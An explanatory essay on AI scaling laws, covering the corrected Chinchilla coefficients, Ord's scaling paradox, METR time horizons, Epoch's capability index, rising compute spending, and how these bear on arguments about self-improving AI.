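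The published coefficients were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of that paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit gives about 20, in line with the ratio used for Chinchilla and the original paper's other two methods.

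| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

With the corrected coefficients, Chinchilla's penalty for limited size is 0.081 and its penalty for limited data is 0.075, which gives a total loss of 1.974. Ten times the compute would pay for 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the total to 1.921. So the total loss falls by only 2.7 per cent, but the part above the floor falls by 34 per cent. (The original coefficients give 3.5 and 30 per cent.)

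The next table repeats this calculation from much smaller budgets upwards. The last two rows lie well beyond the models behind the fit.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.81 | 2.63 | |
| 1/1,000 | 0.54 | 2.35 | 10.4 per cent |
| 1/100 | 0.36 | 2.17 | 7.7 per cent |
| 1/10 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 5.5 per cent |
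| 1 | 0.16 | 1.97 | 3.9 per cent |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.92 | 2.7 per cent |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.89 | 1.8 per cent |

The loss above the floor falls by about a third at every step, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss forms a curve because the floor makes up a growing share of it, rising from 69 per cent in the top row to 96 per cent in the bottom row.

This probably explains why Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the floor is a smaller share of the total for small models. The first step in the table cuts the total by 10.4 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that the 2020 exponent implies, although the two teams used different text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used larger models, saw a slight curve in the plot of loss against compute.

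Lu (2026) explains how the two penalties combine in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. If a developer always splits the budget optimally, the loss above the floor is a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), which is 0.18 with the corrected coefficients. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 49 times the compute, whereas halving the total loss under the 2020 law takes a million times the compute. A 70-fold increase in compute between GPT generations would remove slightly more than half of the loss that a better model could remove.

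The reductions in raw loss almost exactly match the series in Walsh's example. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about two-thirds as much as the one before, and all the increases after Chinchilla combined can reduce it by at most 0.157. This limit exists because no predictor could do any better on the text. It may not limit what a model can do, which depends on how much capability a small reduction in loss adds.

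### Ord's scaling paradox

The best-known case that these returns are very poor is the philosopher Toby Ord's Forethought essay on the scaling paradox. Ord defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. Under the 2020 scaling laws, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th power, and the amount of data as the 11th.

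For comparison, computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely higher than 3. Ord added that better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year without changing the exponent. Ord concluded that the scaling laws were impressively smooth and long-lasting but were evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

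This result depends partly on measuring accuracy as 1/loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss can't fall below 1.817, so this accuracy can't rise above 0.55. Chinchilla is already at 0.51. A perfect predictor would score only 9 per cent higher, so no amount of compute could double the score. Ord noticed that the Chinchilla curve bends and took this as a sign of even worse scaling than a power law, which is correct for 1/loss. But any model close to perfect prediction will look bad on this measure, because the loss includes the unpredictability of the text itself.

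In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues suggested measuring the loss's distance from its floor instead. They thought this would be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve quality. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss above the floor, the compute required grows as accuracy to the power of 5.6 with the corrected coefficients and 6.5 with the original ones. Doubling accuracy then takes 49 or 88 times the compute, respectively.

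That measure also has a weakness, because the floor is only an estimate. The two sets of coefficients give floors of 1.69 and 1.82. With the first, Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 above the floor, and with the second it is 0.16. Uncertainty about the floor matters more as models get closer to it.

Doubling 1/loss can also be a much bigger change than it sounds. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Whether 1/loss or this probability is the more natural measure depends on what the model is for.

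All of these measures show some form of diminishing returns, and Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the exponent being 20. But that figure comes from one choice of scale and a fit that ignores the floor, so it shouldn't be used in an argument about takeoff as a basic fact about AI.

### Why the exponent is small

There are some theoretical reasons to expect a small exponent, but none gives its exact value. Kaplan and colleagues pointed to simpler statistical models, in which the exponent is very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

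A rich subject can make returns diminish steeply. Suppose a model predicts each new case from the most similar one it has seen. If cases differ in only one respect, twice as many examples halve the typical distance to the nearest match. Halving the distance takes 4 times as many examples if cases differ in two respects, and 1,024 times as many if they differ in ten. With ten, an error proportional to that distance would fall as the number of examples to the power −0.1, which is close in size to the exponent of 0.095 for data. Language varies in far more than ten ways, so this is at best a rough guide.

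Hoffmann and colleagues started from theorems about simpler cases. For two-layer networks, theory suggests that the penalty for limited size should fall with the square root of the number of parameters, an exponent of 0.5. For data, 0.5 is the best exponent that the usual kind of training can guarantee. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted lower exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and suggested that future models and training methods should aim to raise them. If both reached 0.5, halving the loss above the floor would take 16 times the compute instead of 49.

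Two kinds of algorithmic progress affect the feedback loop differently. On Ord's account, most progress lets models reach the same error with less compute but leaves the scaling exponents unchanged. A method that raised the exponents would change how steeply returns diminish. Ord regards the human mind, which learns from far less text than these models do, as evidence that methods with much better scaling are possible.

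Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and called the ones for model size and compute "especially mysterious". They said it is difficult to know when to trust the laws without a theory. The only way to find out whether a scaling law still holds at a larger compute budget is to train a larger model.

### Staying on the curve or falling below it

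Gwern's note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that returns to scale have always diminished, and that a report of "diminishing returns" should mean that results are worse than the known power laws predict.

In the worked example, a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute should have a loss of 1.92. If it does, returns have diminished exactly as expected, and companies can plan around this because they know roughly what the next improvement will cost. If its loss is 1.95, its developer has gotten less than half the expected improvement, which would be a reason to stop building larger models, or at least to find out what had gone wrong.

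If a model does worse than a scaling law predicts, scaling hasn't necessarily failed. The law describes the best results from a particular way of training, and developers can make mistakes. Gopher made poor use of its compute because it was too large and was trained on too little text. Chinchilla corrected both problems with almost the same amount of compute.

The distinction matters for interpreting reports in late 2024 that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had "hit a wall". That November, The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Outsiders couldn't tell at the time which kind of diminishing returns these reports described, because the companies kept their models' losses secret.

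OpenAI published its record in November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4o at about 0.904, o3 at 0.902 and GPT-4.5 at 0.876. GPT-4's loss was therefore about 8 per cent lower than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-4.5's was about 4 per cent lower than GPT-4's.

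That fits the report about Orion, but it is weak evidence of a shortfall because the Chinchilla formula also implies shrinking percentage falls at this scale. To show that GPT-4.5 did worse than the curve predicts, we would need to know how much compute each model used and the lowest achievable error on OpenAI's code.

Over a longer period, the loss has fallen unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022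 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Some models now have a loss below 0.8, and OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with its first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. gw didn't claim to be certain, but thought that any other explanation should have to be shown to be better than this one.

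If gw is right, the flat years don't test the scaling law, because the law predicts lower loss only when compute increases. GPT-4.5 supports this reading, since it was the only much larger model of the period and the only one with a clearly lower loss.

The sudden change could also be partly due to measurement error. Ord suspects that it is, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of test text. Mowshowitz thinks an error is unlikely but possible, and mentions that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. That change could distort comparisons with the earliest models, but it came too early to explain a break in 2026.

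Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time, which gives some further support to the view that pretraining still works. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve in December 2026. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Kaplan still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

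The claim that pretraining could no longer lower the loss was therefore wrong. It is harder to tell whether the largest models are exactly on the old curve, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted loss against time rather than compute. Loss falls over time because of both more compute and better algorithms, so gains from one could hide a shortfall in the other.

Experiments on smaller models can separate the two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the advice to increase model size and data together and found that it holds up despite the problems with the original fit. *Skaling* (2026) compared several formulas on large grids of training runs. The Chinchilla formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss on the full grids. But in two of the comparisons, its errors far outside the fitted range were about three and six times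 as large as those within it, and they grew further when the fit used only part of the grid. The Delphi project, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), reports scaling laws that extrapolate 300-fold beyond the fitted range. That is further than the 70-fold step between GPT generations, so a developer who runs careful small experiments has a reasonable chance of noticing a shortfall at the next step.

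## From lower error to greater ability

The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 16 per cent between GPT-4 and the company's first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

That sounds modest beside what AI systems did with mathematics in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, roughly a century of working time for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture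 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Some of this ability came from later stages of training, whose effects the loss doesn't measure. But even without those stages, a small drop in loss can correspond to a large gain in ability.

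### One improvement on several scales

Suppose a model works through tasks one step at a time, and each new generation is half as likely as the last to make a mistake on a step. The table covers seven generations. The rating rises by 120 points per generation. In chess, a player with a 120-point lead wins about two games in three.

| Generation | Success per step | Score on a test of 100-step tasks | Chess-style rating | Steps completed half the time |
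|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.02% | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.7% | 120 | 17 |
| 3 | 98% | 13% | 240 | 34 |
| 4 | 99% | 37% | 360 | 69 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 61% | 480 | 138 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 78% | 600 | 277 |
| 7 | 99.875% | 88% | 720 | 554 |

Success per step rises by 4 percentage points, then 2, then 1, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. The rating rises at a constant pace, as it did in Felten's graph of chess programs. The number of steps doubles each time, which looks like exponential growth. All three columns describe the same seven models, which is why Walsh's remark about choosing a scale matters.

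The test score follows an S-shaped curve, even though the models improve in the same way throughout. Its gains grow from about 2 points to 24 and then shrink to 10, because no score can pass 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the first four generations would think progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last three would think it was running out.

Real benchmarks often reach this stage within a few years or months. Their ceilings can also be lower than 100 per cent if the answer key contains mistakes, and their floors can be higher than zero, since guessing on a four-option test scores 25 per cent on average. A slowdown on a nearly solved benchmark, or a sudden jump on one where earlier models scored close to zero, is therefore poor evidence about whether returns are diminishing.

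Progress can also be measured in revenue, which depends on what customers need. If they paid in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do, revenue would double with each generation. But a customer who needed 500-step jobs done correctly nine times out of ten would buy none of the seven models. Competition can also lower prices while models improve, so revenue may rise more slowly than usefulness. Altman's claim that the value of intelligence rises steeply is about this economic measure, so loss curves can't confirm it.

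### Reliability over many steps

If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. This equals one half when *n* = ln(½)/ln(*p*), the formula behind the last column of the table. It gives about 69 steps for a reliability of 99 per cent and 138 for 99.5 per cent, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks hide much of the benefit of scaling. The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier outcomes, and that the model can never correct a mistake. The paper then reports experiments on how real models behave.

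The task was designed to need almost no knowledge or planning. Each model was given a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69.

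Larger models kept going for more turns, and the improvement didn't seem to shrink as models grew. This evidence is limited because no model family had more than four sizes, and Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law to so few.

The early failures suggest that mistakes aren't independent. To check, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed accurate after a long record of correct answers, but mistakes in the record still led them to make more. A likely reason is that training rewards a model for continuing a text in the same pattern. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

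Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model had a constant error rate, GPT-5 would be getting 99.99 per cent of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would be enough for a list five times as long.

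Ord found a similar pattern in tasks very different from adding numbers. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* looked at results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. They fitted a simple model well, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. The agent's half-life is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. For it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the tasks would have to take a human no more than 19 minutes, and for 99 per cent, less than one minute.

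Ord thought the pattern might arise because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

There is good reason to expect exceptions, because an AI agent can test and fix its code, as a programmer can. If a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and it has an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps instead of 69. Better error correction can therefore make a model much more capable even if its reliability at each step stays the same.

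Tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. Suppose a model is 98 per cent reliable per step on half of all tasks and 99.8 per cent reliable on the other half. It completes 48 per cent of 100-step tasks. If its failure rate were the same on every task, that score would imply that it completes only 5 per cent of 400-step tasks. It actually completes 22 per cent, because it still does fairly well on the easier half. The compounding argument shows that small gains in reliability can matter a great deal, but its exact numbers are unreliable for real work.

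### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made task length a widely used measure of AI ability. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter ones. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, and the agent may finish much faster.

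METR first found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Its January update (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023. Few tasks remained that the newest models couldn't do, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the November report public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Whether AI's own contribution to research explains the faster doubling is a separate question.

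Compounding reliability can't easily account for tenfold growth by itself. Suppose the chance of a mistake is proportional to the loss above the floor, though nobody has shown this. Doubling the horizon would then take 49 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the horizon would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Most of the actual growth would have to come from something else, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better recovery from mistakes. Alternatively, mistakes may fall much faster than loss.

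The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, that could also affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they had.

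Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute, under which an agent that succeeds on 93 per cent of 3-minute tasks should succeed on only 48 per cent of 30-minute ones. If later doublings are harder, a steady doubling time understates how much progress has sped up since models passed the 30-minute mark.

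A larger limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, and such tasks are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a model with a 27-hour horizon clearly can't do everything a person can do in 27 hours.

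### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index takes another approach to the problem of ceilings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is the basis for the index, assumed that every benchmark has an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. The slope α is large when all the questions are about equally hard, because a slightly better model then gets many more of them right.

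Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The models don't all need to take the same tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their scores on B link them.

The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them using WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The formula implies that GPT-5 scores only 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on WinoGrande, 93% against 83%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty equal to GPT-5's capability, the gain would be 24 points, from 26% to 50%.

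The best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 a year on the index. This is compatible with METR's exponential growth because Ho and colleagues found that the index closely tracks the *logarithm* of the time horizon, explaining 85 per cent of the variation between models. Each extra 0.19 on the index doubles the horizon, so a rise of 0.55 multiplies it by 7.6 each year. The same models can therefore support a picture of either steady or explosive progress, depending on the measure.

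Neither measure settles the "true" shape of progress. The spacing on the index depends partly on the assumption that every benchmark has the same kind of S-curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale. Each doubling of time horizon adds as much as all the growth before it, so if ability were proportional to time horizon, models would have gained as much ability in the past 3.6 months as in the entire earlier history of AI, which is hard to believe.

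The index also reduces each model to one number. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI urges similar caution about the faster progress it found from 2024. Progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that doesn't let models use external tools, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

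Naam, whose 2014 model of self-improvement approached a ceiling, has since tested these measures against work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. At 80 per cent success, these horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could do in the company's own research, and 41 times as long as Google's figure. For the best models in September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that the real horizon was about 12 minutes.

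So benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to messy work. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because horizons at 80 per cent success are very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15 per cent are, an agent must succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Assuming a constant failure rate throughout each task, this cuts the agent's horizon to about a quarter. If 19 per cent are impossible, the horizon falls to about an eighteenth. Benchmarks mostly leave such tasks out, so some of Naam's gap could come from unclear or impossible requests.

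### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026, the choice of measure became a practical question for companies that wanted to slow AI development together. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on loss, or equivalently perplexity, along with other measurements. A company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought a limit on loss would work much better than one on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

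Kaplan welcomed the proposal but, in oaoage's summary, saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan supported the first point with scores on a capability index called AECI:

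| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed but the index rose by 22 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points lower than o3. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so a lower loss did come with greater ability. The gains from reinforcement learning were larger, but they may fade, and we can't use a scaling law for loss to predict when.

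In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast models' capability improves when their loss does not. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the result holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

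### The measure the objections need

The relevant measure for an argument about self-improvement is how much AI research speeds up when models improve. Loss, ratings and time horizons matter here only as far as they predict that speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues express this link as the percentage by which research productivity rises when Epoch's index rises by one unit. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding faster training methods, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A feedback loop could run on narrow capabilities alone, so AI that is mediocre at most jobs could still speed up its own development. Models could also become useful in many jobs but lack some ability that AI research requires.

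Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, divides the loop in the same way in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A rise on the index leads to more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the index again. He concluded that the first link was stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise on the index had recently produced a large increase in the research work that AI could do.

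Research combines work that computers can check, such as making training code run faster, with decisions they can't check, such as which idea to pursue. The Riemann proof and METR's longest tasks show how much models have improved at the checkable work. The models failed when METR asked them for new evaluations, a task closer to the decisions that computers can't check.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs, but this share still has to be converted into speed. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast, and a longer time horizon on the AI's half wouldn't speed it up further.

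## Rising spending on training and on longer reasoning

On most of these measures, AI has improved at a steady or rising pace since 2020, although each improvement took far more compute than the one before. Companies kept up this pace by multiplying their compute every year.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and loss follows the 2020 curve, with its exponent of 0.05. Each year then multiplies the loss by 0.933, a fall of about 7 per cent. After ten years, compute has grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and the loss has halved. If a company instead started with one unit of compute and added one more each year, it would have 11 units after ten years, and its loss on the same curve would be 11 per cent lower.

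### How fast spending has grown

The compute used in leading language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, the loss on the 2020 curve would halve in 8.6 years. The cost of those runs has grown more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year.

If both trends continued until the loss halved, a training run would cost almost 50,000 times as much. A company that spends $500 million on a run today would then need about $24 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's current annual output. Exponential growth in spending can offset diminishing returns for years, but the power law might continue to hold after spending can no longer grow that fast.

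The largest training run that outsiders can estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times the compute used for GPT-4, released a little over two years earlier, or about fourfold growth a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive known run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. A trend of 3.5 times a year would have produced a larger increase by now. Either growth in spending on single runs has slowed, or the public record is missing some of the biggest runs. The latter is likely, because companies disclose little about recent models.

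The final training run is also a small part of compute spending on research and development, and a scaling law gives only the cost of that run, not the cost of working out what to run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12 per cent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

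Total spending by the leading developers has grown even faster than their known training runs suggest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which own many of the data centres, together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the same quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the full year at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

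| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, latest year | 1.8 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times |

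The figures in the lower rows limit those in the upper rows. If companies spend 84 per cent more on chips that are 49 per cent better value, they get about 2.7 times as much new computing power, close to the measured 2.5. The leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't keep growing for ever.

### The critics' models on a growing budget

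Gwern objected that Naam's model holds resources fixed. In the model, a mind of level *x* does 4*x* units of work, and building a mind of level *y* takes *y*² units. If the available hardware instead doubles with every generation, the level-1 mind still builds a level-2 mind, but that mind has twice the hardware, so it does 16 units of work instead of 8 and builds a level-4 mind. The level-4 mind has four times the original hardware, so it does 64 units and builds a level-8 mind.

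Naam also thought difficulty might well rise exponentially with intelligence, as it does in some chemistry problems. The table includes a version where each extra level doubles the work, again with 4 units for level 2.

| Generation | Square law, fixed hardware | Square law, hardware doubles | Exponential difficulty, fixed hardware | Exponential difficulty, hardware doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
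| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 32 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 512 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

With fixed hardware, both versions stop at level 4. If hardware doubles every generation, the level grows exponentially under the square law, at the same rate as the hardware. Under exponential difficulty, it grows roughly linearly, by a little over one level per generation. A cube law falls in between, with the level eventually rising by 41 per cent a generation.

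This growth depends on somebody continuing to supply hardware, so it isn't an intelligence explosion. If the supply stopped growing at generation 10, the square-law series would climb from 512 towards a new ceiling of 2,048.

The result changes again if better AI attracts the extra hardware. If hardware grows in proportion to the AI's level, a level-*x* mind does 4*x*² units of work and builds a mind of level 2*x*. The levels then double indefinitely, even under the square law that Naam used to show them converging. If hardware grows faster than that, progress accelerates. But this feedback depends on customers, investors and construction crews, so it can't produce a takeoff in days.

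Similarly, in Felten's equation, if the number of machines doing design work grows exponentially, intelligence grows slightly faster than that number, even though each machine's design ability rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. In Walsh's series, more money could shorten the time each generation takes, but intelligence would still level off at twice its starting level. Chollet's 2012 model already allowed linear or faster progress when resources grow exponentially, so it does not need to be rerun with rising spending.

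### Two more things to buy with compute

Until 2024, most extra training compute went into pretraining on more text. Companies then began spending heavily on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as those in mathematics or programming, a model attempts each problem many times. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need a human solution to imitate, so it can find methods that people haven't thought of. But it may get only one verdict of right or wrong for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a right answer for every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as pretraining.

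Longer reasoning uses compute after training. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it split up the problem, check its work and abandon an approach that fails. More steps take more inference compute, which has to be paid for with every answer. Reinforcement learning complements longer reasoning by teaching the model to use a long chain of reasoning well. In one comparison that Ord describes, the trained model wrote about 30 times as much as the base model, and the extra length raised its score more than the training did at a fixed length.

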